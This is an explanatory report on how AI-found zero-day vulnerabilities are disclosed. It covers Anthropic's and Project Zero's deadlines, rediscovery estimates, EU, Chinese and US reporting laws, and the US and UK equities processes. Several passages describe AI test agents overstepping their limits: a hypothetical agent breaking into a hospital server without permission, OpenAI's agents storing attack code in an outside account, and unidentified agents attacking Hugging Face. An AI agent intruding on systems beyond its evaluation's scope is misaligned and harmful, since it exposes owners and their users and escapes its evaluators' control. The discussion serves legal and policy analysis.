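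Suppose Anthropic and Project Zero both report the same high-severity flaw on January 4, 2027. If the maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will look for a coordinator on January 19. Anthropic's deadline is February 3, or February 17 if it grants an extension. Project Zero's deadline is April 4, assuming the team applies the period in force on the day of the report. On that assumption, a flaw it reports on February 1 stays private until May 2, while one it reports on February 2 becomes public on April 3.

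A vendor that releases updates on the second Tuesday of each month, as Microsoft does, has releases due on January 12, February 9 and March 9. To meet Anthropic's deadline, it has to finish the fix in eight days, issue a special update or get an extension. It could meet Project Zero's deadline with any of the three releases. Project Zero created its old grace period for this kind of clash, after a vendor's monthly release was scheduled for two days after a deadline. The new policy has no grace period, so the same clash could recur once Project Zero's deadline drops to 30 days.

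The effect of Project Zero's change also depends on how quickly the vendor releases a patch. If the patch comes out on January 12, the details would have become public on February 11 under the old rule, but under the new one they stay private until April 4 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. If the patch comes out on April 2, users have two days to install it before the details are published, instead of the 30 days they would have had under the old rule.

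### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Anthropic and Project Zero both argue that attackers are now more likely to find a flaw while it is still private. The strength of that argument depends on the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that someone else finds within a year.

Call that share r. After a year, a share of 1 − r is still undiscovered by anyone else. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate, the undiscovered share shrinks by the same proportion each day, so after t days it is (1 − r)^(t/365). The chance that someone else has found a particular flaw within t days is therefore:

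1 − (1 − r)^(t/365)

Two studies from 2017 give older estimates of r. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, estimated that other people rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, put the figure at about 5.7% for a private collection of zero-days. The 90% in the table illustrates a very high rate, which nobody has measured.

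| Share found again within a year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 15% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 90% (illustrative) | 17% | 25% | 32% | 43% |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery for every 38 flaws if the yearly rediscovery rate is 15%, and about one for every four if the rate is 90%. The older estimates therefore offer little support for a 30-day deadline, but a rate near 90% would support it strongly.

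Evidence from 2026 suggests that the rate has risen, but it doesn't show by how much. Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared Big Sleep with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks it. Google uses both to find flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In six months Big Sleep found 45 flaws and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25% overlap. Separate experiments put the possible overlap at about 60%. These figures can't be used as values for r because they measure how often two of one company's tools find the same flaws.

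Other signs of rediscovery are harder to interpret. Project Zero also describes a Windows flaw that 15 people reported, but it came from an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw, so many of them were probably looking in the same place. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty program receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but without the total number of reports, that figure doesn't show whether a larger share are duplicates. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Anthropic as saying it is seeing more rediscovery, but the quoted statement gives no rate.

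The formula also counts every new finder as an attacker, although many will report the flaw to the vendor. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being an attacker, the 43% would fall to about 5.5% and the 17% to about 1.9%. The formula also uses a constant rate of rediscovery, which is a simplification. When a stronger model comes out, many people may use it to search the same software for flaws in the same week. Most rediscoveries would then happen before day 30, and a shorter deadline would prevent fewer of them.

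### Can vendors fix flaws in 30 days?

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* log shows how much faster vendors would have to fix flaws. By November 3, 2026, 46 of the year's reports were old enough to have reached the 90-day deadline. Vendors had fixed 15 of them within 30 days, 21 within 60 and 37 within 90. They fixed three more in the next two weeks, when the old grace period could still have covered them, and left six unfixed.

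If vendors kept working at that speed, a 30-day deadline would leave about two-thirds of these flaws public and unfixed, compared with a fifth at 90 days. Publication is also worse for users than rediscovery, because it informs every attacker at once. The shorter deadline helps users only if it makes vendors much faster, which is presumably why Project Zero gave them until 2028. Vendors had told the team that an immediate change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes.

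Vendors also warned that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, and that some vendors might stop trying. Project Zero already knew that some companies put its reports first, and argued that more researchers should set deadlines so that vendors would have to prioritize by impact. That might work at a large company, but if a small one has many reports all due in 30 days, it can't use the deadlines to decide which to fix first.

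Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, objected that Google isn't a neutral party, because it benefits when it publishes flaws in competitors' products. But five of the six overdue flaws in the log were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, took the maintainers' side, warning that they would eventually "burn out and give up", ITPro reports. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. The log is consistent with her claim. The Linux kernel and FreeType, a program for displaying fonts, account for nine of the fixes, and the slowest took 31 days. Apple, Samsung and Google were much slower.

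Her reply is good evidence that volunteers can fix the flaws in a few clear reports within a month, but Hutchins was worried about the total workload. Nine fixes for two well-known projects over most of a year isn't a heavy load. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Christopher Robinson estimates that each report takes two to eight hours, so 20 reports arriving on the same day would take a volunteer 40 to 160 hours, which could use up every evening and weekend before a 30-day deadline.

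Making the reports public sooner wouldn't reduce that work. On an open-source security mailing list, a contributor who signs as Greg (2026) argued that giving up the private period would only add interruptions and slow maintainers down. He wanted to save urgent alerts for real emergencies. Spacing out the reports would help more, because each 30-day period could start when the maintainer has time to use it. However, the finder would hold more unreported flaws in the meantime.

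### Getting the fix to users

A released patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Willis also describes an earlier delay, which he calls the upstream patch gap. For example, a chip company may fix its driver, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in its own update. Since July 2025, Project Zero has tried to shorten this delay. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the affected product, without technical details, so that manufacturers know a fix may be coming.

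Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero no longer thinks secrecy helps much once a patch is out. It assumes that attackers can turn a patch into a working exploit almost immediately, and that withholding the details gives users a false sense of security. The first assumption seems reasonable for open-source software, where anyone can read the change. It is less certain for closed-source software, where an attacker first has to compare two versions of the compiled program, although AI models make that easier too. Publishing the details helps less capable attackers who couldn't have worked them out, so Anthropic's 30-day wait probably still protects some people.

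Industrial and medical systems are the hardest cases. A power station may be able to update its controllers only during a planned shutdown, and a hospital can't take all its infusion pumps out of use at once. For these operators, the difference between 30 and 90 days may not matter, because both periods end before they can install a patch. They need to know how to protect an unpatched system, such as by blocking outside connections or turning off the faulty feature. Project Zero wants vendors to prepare measures of this kind. Anthropic's exception for critical infrastructure leaves room for a finder to agree to keep the exploit private for longer while the vendor tells operators how to protect themselves.

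### Has Anthropic kept to its own deadlines?

In June 2026, Garrity accused Anthropic of letting deadlines pass. Ten flaws in its public ledger were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and another 168 would reach that age within a month. Anthropic's November announcement supports the charge, because it gave maintainers 30 more days for critical and high-severity flaws already past the 90-day deadline. IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*, a Chinese news report, adds that on January 1, 2027, Anthropic will start publishing those still unfixed.

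Anthropic had reason to hesitate because most of the flaws it had disclosed had no known patch, and publishing them together would have helped attackers. But maintainers who saw the old deadline pass without consequences may not take the new one seriously.

Garrity also complained that the policy contradicted itself. It called for sharing details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but also for waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The current text keeps both sentences but changes the 90 days to 30 or 45 and the 45 days to 30. The two sentences are compatible if "details" means a short notice and "full technical details" means everything an attacker would need, but the policy defines neither term.

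The wording matters most when the vendor never releases a patch. Anthropic could then publish everything at the deadline. Or it could publish a short notice and withhold the rest indefinitely, because the 30-day wait for full details begins only when a patch is available. A vendor can't tell from the text how much attackers will learn on February 3. Anthropic could settle the question by listing what it publishes at each stage and recording in its ledger why it extends any deadline.

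## Which laws require vulnerabilities to be reported to the state?

The EU and China both require companies to report certain flaws in their own products to the state. In the EU, the duty begins when an attacker has used the flaw, and in China, it begins when the company learns of the flaw. The United States has no general duty of this kind. An evaluator that finds a zero-day in someone else's software usually doesn't have to report it to any of these governments, but telling the vendor can start the vendor's own reporting deadline.

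### What manufacturers must report in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Its reporting duty took effect on September 11, 2026, and most of its other rules will apply from December 11, 2027, according to Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026). Under Article 14 (official text, EUR-Lex), a manufacturer must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product in three stages.

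The manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, both counted from when it becomes aware that someone has exploited the flaw. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. A company that learned of an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, December 7, 2026, would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send the warning and 9 a.m. on Thursday to send the notification. If it released a fix on December 21, its final report would be due by January 4. If it never produced a fix or workaround, the 14-day period wouldn't start, but the authorities could ask for an update.

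Companies don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but they must report the ones they learn about, even in products they no longer support. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) says a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period. An evaluator's email describing a break-in could presumably do the same.

The report goes through an online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product-security decisions. A manufacturer without a main establishment in the EU reports to the team in the country of its authorized representative or, if it has none, of its main importer, distributor or users. A report to the wrong team may be invalid, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*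 (2026). The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the response team can do so if the manufacturer is too slow.

Reporting a flaw doesn't by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, but this protection doesn't cover selling insecure software. A company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The platform will collect details of unfixed flaws that attackers are using. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by cyberresilienceact.eu, calls this "an extraordinary target". Because of this risk, a response team can delay sharing a report with other countries, for example while a finder and vendor are coordinating disclosure. In rarer cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline. Delegated Regulation 2026/881, published in April 2026, sets out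 the grounds for delay. It didn't change the manufacturer's own deadlines, and Help Net Security reported the same deadlines when the platform opened.

### Is a test agent a "malicious actor"?

The CRA counts a vulnerability as actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that a "malicious actor" has used it on a system "without permission of the system owner". Suppose a test agent uses a zero-day in a commercial file-transfer program to enter a hospital's server without the hospital's permission. The agent's logs are reliable evidence of this, so whether the program's manufacturer has to report the flaw depends on the meaning of "malicious", which the CRA doesn't define.

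The manufacturer could argue that nobody here was malicious, since the evaluator meant no harm and the law doesn't recognize an agent as having intentions of its own. It could add that "malicious" must narrow the definition, because "without permission" already covers every uninvited intruder. A regulator could reply that the agent stole data exactly as a criminal would, and that a manufacturer can't investigate an intruder's motives within 24 hours.

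The manufacturer has the better reading of the text if the evaluator has come forward and nobody else has used the flaw. Until then, relying on that reading would be unwise. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it, and an anonymous break-in is good evidence of a malicious actor.

The US definition of an exploited vulnerability would cover the agent more easily than the CRA's, because it requires malicious code but not a malicious actor. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the CRA's concept with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists publicly. CISA looks for reliable evidence that an actor ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission.

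Under Recital 68 of the CRA, manufacturers shouldn't have to report flaws that people discover without malicious intent, through good-faith testing "to promote the security or safety of the system owner and its users". This fits a flaw that an agent finds in the evaluator's own copy of a program, but it fits the hospital break-in poorly, because the evaluator was measuring a model and the hospital never asked for help. From the hospital's point of view, an intruder read its files. Other hospitals with the same software need a warning whatever the intruder's motive. The agent may also have left its exploit where a criminal could find it, as OpenAI's agents did when they stored attack code in an outside account.

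The break-in fits neither category, because it isn't clearly malicious and isn't good-faith testing for the owner's benefit. The manufacturer can still report it voluntarily, and should if other customers are exposed.

The CRA separately requires manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, even when there is no malice. Its example is an attacker putting malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. The manufacturer must say in its early warning whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which implies that some reportable incidents involve neither. If a test agent planted code in a software company's update system, the company would have to report the incident within 24 hours even if it knew it was accidental.

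### Flaws in components

From December 2027, a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if no one has exploited it. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code or documentation. Article 13(6) sets no fixed deadline.

This duty could bind AI developers, because a company that sells a desktop app in the EU is a manufacturer. If its test agents found a flaw in an open-source library that the app contains, the company would have to tell the maintainers and could not keep the flaw secret to use it as a test item. The duty to share fixes also partly addresses the complaint of FFmpeg's volunteers that a rich company had left them to write the fixes. However, if 50 companies ship the same library and all find the same flaw, its maintainers may receive 50 reports.

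Maintainers often have no duty to report vulnerabilities to the state. The CRA covers stewards, its term for organizations that systematically support commercial open-source software, but their reporting duty does not start until December 2027, according to Help Net Security. The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment* (2026) reports that in October 2026, security firms using AI models disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that exploitation attempts began before the fix was out. Only companies selling products that contain PHP could have been required to report these flaws in the EU.

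### Coordinators and the European database

Article 12 of the NIS2 directive requires every EU country to designate one of its response teams as a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator does much the same work as CERT/CC when a finder or vendor asks for help, and finders can report anonymously. An evaluator who gets no reply from a vendor can therefore turn to a national team, but doing so means telling a state body about an unfixed flaw.

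Evaluators can also report flaws and incidents voluntarily under Article 15 of the CRA. Help Net Security reports that the platform doesn't accept these reports yet, so they have to go to a response team or ENISA by another route. If the report concerns a flaw that attackers are already using, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay, which would start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline.

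The response team must keep a voluntary report confidential, and sending one creates no new duties for the sender. But this protection has an exception for the investigation and prosecution of crimes. An evaluator that reports a zero-day by explaining how its agent broke into a hospital may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. It should still report, but get legal advice on the wording first.

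ENISA also runs the European vulnerability database, where manufacturers and users can check for publicly known flaws. ENISA adds a flaw reported under the CRA only once a fix or workaround exists and the manufacturer agrees, so the database doesn't give attackers early notice.

### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on September 1, 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force. They apply within China to companies that provide hardware or software, to network operators, and to anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws. A provider that discovers or learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, including the affected versions, the flaw's technical characteristics and the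 harm it could do. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the provider must tell that supplier immediately.

Article 6 of China's vulnerability rules only "encourages" people who find flaws in other companies' products to notify the provider, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarizes Article 4 as banning anyone from collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws. The Chinese text bans this only when it is done illegally, which makes more sense, since Article 6 would otherwise encourage people to report information they weren't allowed to collect.

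Article 9 generally bars finders from publishing a flaw until the provider has released a fix. To publish sooner, they must assess the need with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which then make their own assessment. A Chinese team therefore couldn't copy Project Zero's practice of publishing flaws once a deadline passes, even if they are unfixed. Article 9 also bars finders from publishing tools built to exploit a flaw.

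Article 9 also bars people from sharing undisclosed flaws with anyone overseas except the product's provider, as The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* explains.

### Do China's security services use the reports?

The Strategist argues that the rules are likely to help Chinese espionage between a report and a fix. It cites Recorded Future, a security company, which concluded that China very likely evaluates flaws known to its government for use in spying. The Tribune notes that one of China's national vulnerability databases has links to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. A 2023 Atlantic Council study, *Sleight of Hand*, traced how reports can pass from the industry ministry to bodies connected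 to the intelligence agency.

This evidence shows that the security services have access to reported flaws and a reason to use them. It doesn't connect a particular attack to a particular mandatory report, and Chinese groups might have used more zero-days because they had become better at finding them. The rules' stated purpose is to get flaws fixed and reduce security risks, and the Chinese government routinely denies sponsoring hacking. Still, a finder can decide how much to send a Chinese vendor without proof of past misuse, because the decision depends on who could read the report, and the evidence for that is fairly strong.

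European critics raised a similar concern about the CRA. In 2023, dozens of security experts asked lawmakers to ban agencies from using vulnerability reports made under it for intelligence or offensive purposes. The final reporting articles require confidentiality but do not explicitly ban such use. The danger is smaller than in China because the mandatory reports cover only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

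### Reporting into and out of China

A Chinese AI developer that finds a flaw in foreign software may tell the vendor. If the vendor doesn't reply, the developer can't report the flaw to CERT/CC, because the exception in Article 9 covers only the product's provider. It also can't share the flaw with a foreign testing body that wants to check its model's results.

The written rules require the developer to report a flaw to the ministry only if the flaw also affects a product the developer provides, but the ministry may expect more. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, to the American foundation behind it. The next month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. A cautious AI developer would probably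 report every serious flaw to both the ministry and the software's maintainer.

The Chinese security company 360 said in June 2026 that its AI tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reuters couldn't verify the claim. If it is accurate, the authorities have seen at least 105 of the flaws, but the figure doesn't show whose software they were in or whether the vendors know about them.

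A foreign evaluator reporting to a Chinese vendor should assume that the ministry will have the main details within two days, probably before a fix exists. The evaluator could limit the risk by describing the flaw without attaching a working exploit. Microsoft took this approach in 2025, when it stopped giving early exploit code to security partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

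Some Chinese vendors may not accept a description of a flaw without a working exploit. Since October 2026, Huawei's device bounty program has asked for a complete, runnable demonstration of the attack with full logs, IT之家 reports. Huawei reasonably wants to filter out false reports from AI tools, but the evidence would also help anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw. Withholding the report would usually be worse, because the vendor's customers, many of them outside China, would stay exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. If other vendors share the flaw, the evaluator should consider coordinating with them before telling the Chinese vendor.

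### What US law requires

No general US law requires a finder or vendor to report a flaw to the government, but some industries have narrower rules. For example, makers of new internet-connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing flaws. Britain and Australia require makers of consumer smart devices to publish a contact for flaw reports, but not to pass those reports to the state.

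Most American reporting duties cover incidents rather than vulnerabilities. Certain defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will create a wider duty for operators of systems such as hospitals and power stations. They will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

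CIRCIA's reporting duties can't start until CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its statutory deadline in October 2025 and a later target in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA also missed a September target, then sent the rule to the White House on October 1, where it was still under review as of November 11. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). CISA estimated that its proposed version would cover about 316,000 organizations.

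If a test agent enters a hospital's systems, the hospital might have to report the break-in under CIRCIA, even if nobody acted maliciously. The proposed definition covers substantial incidents that happen "without lawful authority", so a brief look at one harmless file probably wouldn't count. The statute excludes good-faith tests that the system's owner or operator specifically requested. Neither the hospital nor the evaluator would have a separate duty to report the zero-day.

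The table sets out the main duties as of December 2026.

| Who | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: manufacturer | Actively exploited flaw in its product | National response team and ENISA | 24 and 72 hours after becoming aware; final report 14 days after a fix or workaround |
| EU: manufacturer | Severe incident affecting its product's security | National response team and ENISA | 24 and 72 hours after becoming aware; final report one month after the 72-hour notification |
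| EU: manufacturer, from December 11, 2027 | Any flaw it identifies in a component | The component's maker or maintainer | No fixed period |
| EU: evaluator or other finder | Any flaw | National response team or ENISA | Voluntary |
| China: product provider | Any flaw in its product | Industry ministry | Two days |
| China: evaluator or other finder | Flaw in another company's product | The provider | Encouraged, with no deadline |
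| US: finder or vendor | Any flaw | — | No general duty |
| US: certain defense contractors | Cyber incident | Pentagon | 72 hours |
| US: critical-infrastructure operator, once the CIRCIA rule takes effect | Substantial incident; ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours |

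## Who decides whether a state testing body discloses a zero-day?

In the United States, a board of ten departments and agencies decides whether the government reports a zero-day to the software's vendor or keeps it secret. Officials call this an equities process because each agency has an interest, or equity, in what happens to the flaw. The board's rules probably cover CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. In the UK, GCHQ runs a similar equities process for the intelligence agencies, but its published rules don't clearly cover AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

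If a government tells the vendor about a flaw, everyone who runs the software, including the government, can install a fix. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it may be able to get into a suspect's phone or a foreign ministry's network. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees British surveillance powers, explains in *The Equities Process* that such access can help prevent terrorist attacks and identify people involved in sexually exploiting children.

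When an agency keeps a flaw secret, everyone else who uses the software stays exposed. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen its exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

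### How the US board works

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, sets out the American rules. They favor disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

Agencies must submit to the board any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so the board doesn't review flaws already reported to the vendor. It doesn't review poorly configured devices either.

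The board's members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State, and the Treasury, as well as the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the White House budget office. Defense's members include the NSA, which also runs the secretariat. The table shows the timeline for a flaw that an agency submits on Monday, March 1, 2027, assuming another agency objects and each step takes as long as the rules allow.

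| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission, with a recommendation | The agency that knows of the flaw | As soon as practicable | March 1 |
| Notice to the other agencies | The NSA, as secretariat | One business day | March 2 |
| Agreement or objection | Agencies with an interest | Five business days | March 9 |
| Talks to settle the objection | The agencies concerned | Seven business days | March 18 |
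| Decision, by vote if necessary | The board | Monthly meeting | March 31 (assumed) |
| Report to the vendor | Usually the submitting agency | Seven business days, when possible | April 9 |

The vendor would hear about the flaw after 39 days, which is longer than Anthropic will soon allow for fixing a serious flaw. If the submitting agency recommended disclosure and nobody objected, the vendor could hear about it by March 18.

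Board members weigh four kinds of interest. For defense, they consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. For intelligence or police work, they consider how valuable the flaw is and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. The last two interests are relations with industry and relations with other countries, which could be damaged if it came out that the government had known about the flaw.

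An agency that loses the vote can contest the result through the National Security Council. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

An agency can withhold a flaw from the board if a partner agreement restricts what the government may do with it, or if disclosure would affect certain sensitive operations. The agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them to the board's chair. The details are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a contract with an AI developer counts as a partner agreement.

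### What the published numbers show

The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in fiscal year 2023, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions. The board had reconsidered the other 10, which the government had known about since at least the previous year.

The figure doesn't show how often the government chooses secrecy, because the number of flaws submitted for review is classified. It also doesn't show whether disclosure helped anyone. ODNI couldn't say how many of the 39 vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. ODNI should have produced an unclassified count for each year since 2018, but this was the only one it had released when journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day, published *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever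 Report*.

Older claims about how many flaws the NSA discloses or keeps are hard to check. The agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed internally. A former White House official quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought it reasonable to assume that the NSA had already used many of those flaws to gather intelligence. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated from interviews, public documents and budget information that the NSA was keeping only dozens of zero-days. Much of his audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds.

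AI models now find far more flaws than the NSA stockpiles or the board reviews. A board that meets monthly couldn't individually debate even a tenth of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process at the White House under President Obama, call for changes to it because of the coming surge in AI-found flaws.

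President Trump's main step in 2026 was to create another body, a clearinghouse to find and confirm flaws and coordinate patches. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury in the lead, with the NSA among the agencies consulted. The order doesn't mention the equities process. CISA has issued guidance on a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which takes in AI-generated reports on a large scale and removes duplicates. Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programs, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

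### How GCHQ's process works

In November 2018, GCHQ published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, with disclosure as the starting point. The NCSC said at the time that Britain discloses many of the flaws it finds but sometimes judges that keeping one secret serves national security better.

A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, decides first. If they can't agree, the case goes to the GCHQ Equity Board, which includes people from other departments, Bailiwick Express explains. A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board and answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive chairs an oversight committee to which the board can escalate cases, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. In exceptional cases, the decision can go to GCHQ's director and then the foreign secretary.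 ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* states that the panel, board and committee must all approve a decision, but IPCO's account is probably more reliable because IPCO has observed the board at work.

Decision-makers ask whether anyone can fix the flaw, how badly the agencies need it, and how much risk it poses to British users. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they review that decision within 12 months. GCHQ's published account gives no day-by-day timetable like the American one. The process exempts flaws in products that the vendor no longer supports or that were designed with almost no security. It also exempts flaws that a partner has already put through a similar review before sharing them with GCHQ.

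The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, welcomed the UK's publication of its process but objected that nearly all the decision-makers came from British intelligence (*The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*). SecurityWeek pointed out that neither country gives anyone outside government a say. The NCSC answered that if it were separate from the intelligence community, the rest of that community would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less influence over what happened next (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). That is a good argument for including defenders in the decision, but it doesn't explain why hospitals or software companies, which bear much of the risk, aren't represented.

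### Do these rules cover CAISI and AISI?

Both sets of rules are older than either testing body. The US charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, and CAISI is part of the government. If CAISI staff read in a transcript that a model has found a zero-day in Windows, the government knows about the flaw, regardless of who made the model.

A developer could argue that its model, not the government, discovered the flaw, because the same passage also refers to flaws "discovered by" the government. This argument is weak when CAISI chose the target and ran the test. It is stronger when the developer ran the test and gave CAISI only a score, because CAISI would know how capable the model was but not what flaw it found.

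CAISI might also argue that its work is ordinary research. The 2010 version of the process let flaws found in open, unclassified federal research skip the review, although agencies still had to notify the secretariat. But NSA specialists helped CAISI's predecessor with its cyber tests, and research done with their help is harder to call open. CAISI and the NSA still work together. In October, the NSA (2026) and NIST's "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence," which may be CAISI under a new name, jointly issued advice on managing AI incidents.

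The process almost certainly applies when the NSA runs the test. Executive Order 14409 has the agency's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their hacking ability. A zero-day found in one of those tests would first be held by an agency that both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The Pentagon has also used Anthropic's Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government, according to The Next Web. Any new flaw it finds in a commercial product should go to the board.

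AISI has a better claim to be outside the British process. IPCO defines an equity as a vulnerability "known to GCHQ," and AISI isn't part of GCHQ or the wider intelligence community. On that definition, AISI can report a zero-day to the vendor without asking anyone. If it first asks GCHQ's experts to check the flaw, GCHQ will know about it and the process could begin. A civilian institute that wants to be sure it can disclose a flaw should therefore tell the vendor before asking an intelligence agency for help.

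The exemptions create another problem when the UK and US share flaws. If AISI or GCHQ shares a flaw with the US, a confidentiality agreement between the two governments might keep that flaw from the US board, depending on the classified rules. GCHQ also doesn't have to review a flaw that the US has already considered and shared with it.

### Who owns the flaw?

Nobody owns a flaw the way a company owns its code, but the testing agreement can largely settle who may use information about it and who may tell the vendor.

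In 2016, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI then declined to submit the method for an equities review because, it said, its contract covered the use of the method but not the technical details. An AI developer could likewise leave a testing body with nothing to disclose by giving it results but no transcripts, though that would make the results much harder to check.

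A government can also restrict what the developer says. The US executive order on classified information lets officials classify information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A zero-day found in a test the government commissioned could qualify. The government's claim is much weaker if the developer's engineers find the same flaw in their own tests.

CAISI's predecessor made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements made no provision for public transparency about the testing. Executive Order 14409 offers developers nondisclosure terms when they give the government early access. These terms protect a developer's secrets, but if they are too broad, they could also stop the government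 from warning other companies about flaws in their software.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI was both the developer and the vendor, so telling OpenAI was enough. A harder test of CAISI's independence would be a flaw that an intelligence agency might want to use, in another company's operating system.

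### Does AI weaken the case for secrecy?

A secret flaw is useful to a government only while nobody else finds it, and rediscovery seems to be getting more common. ITPro reports that VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities found in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. Even at older estimates of the rediscovery rate, 5.7% to 15% a year, other people would find a quarter to more than half of a government's secret flaws within five years, and the share could be much higher now.

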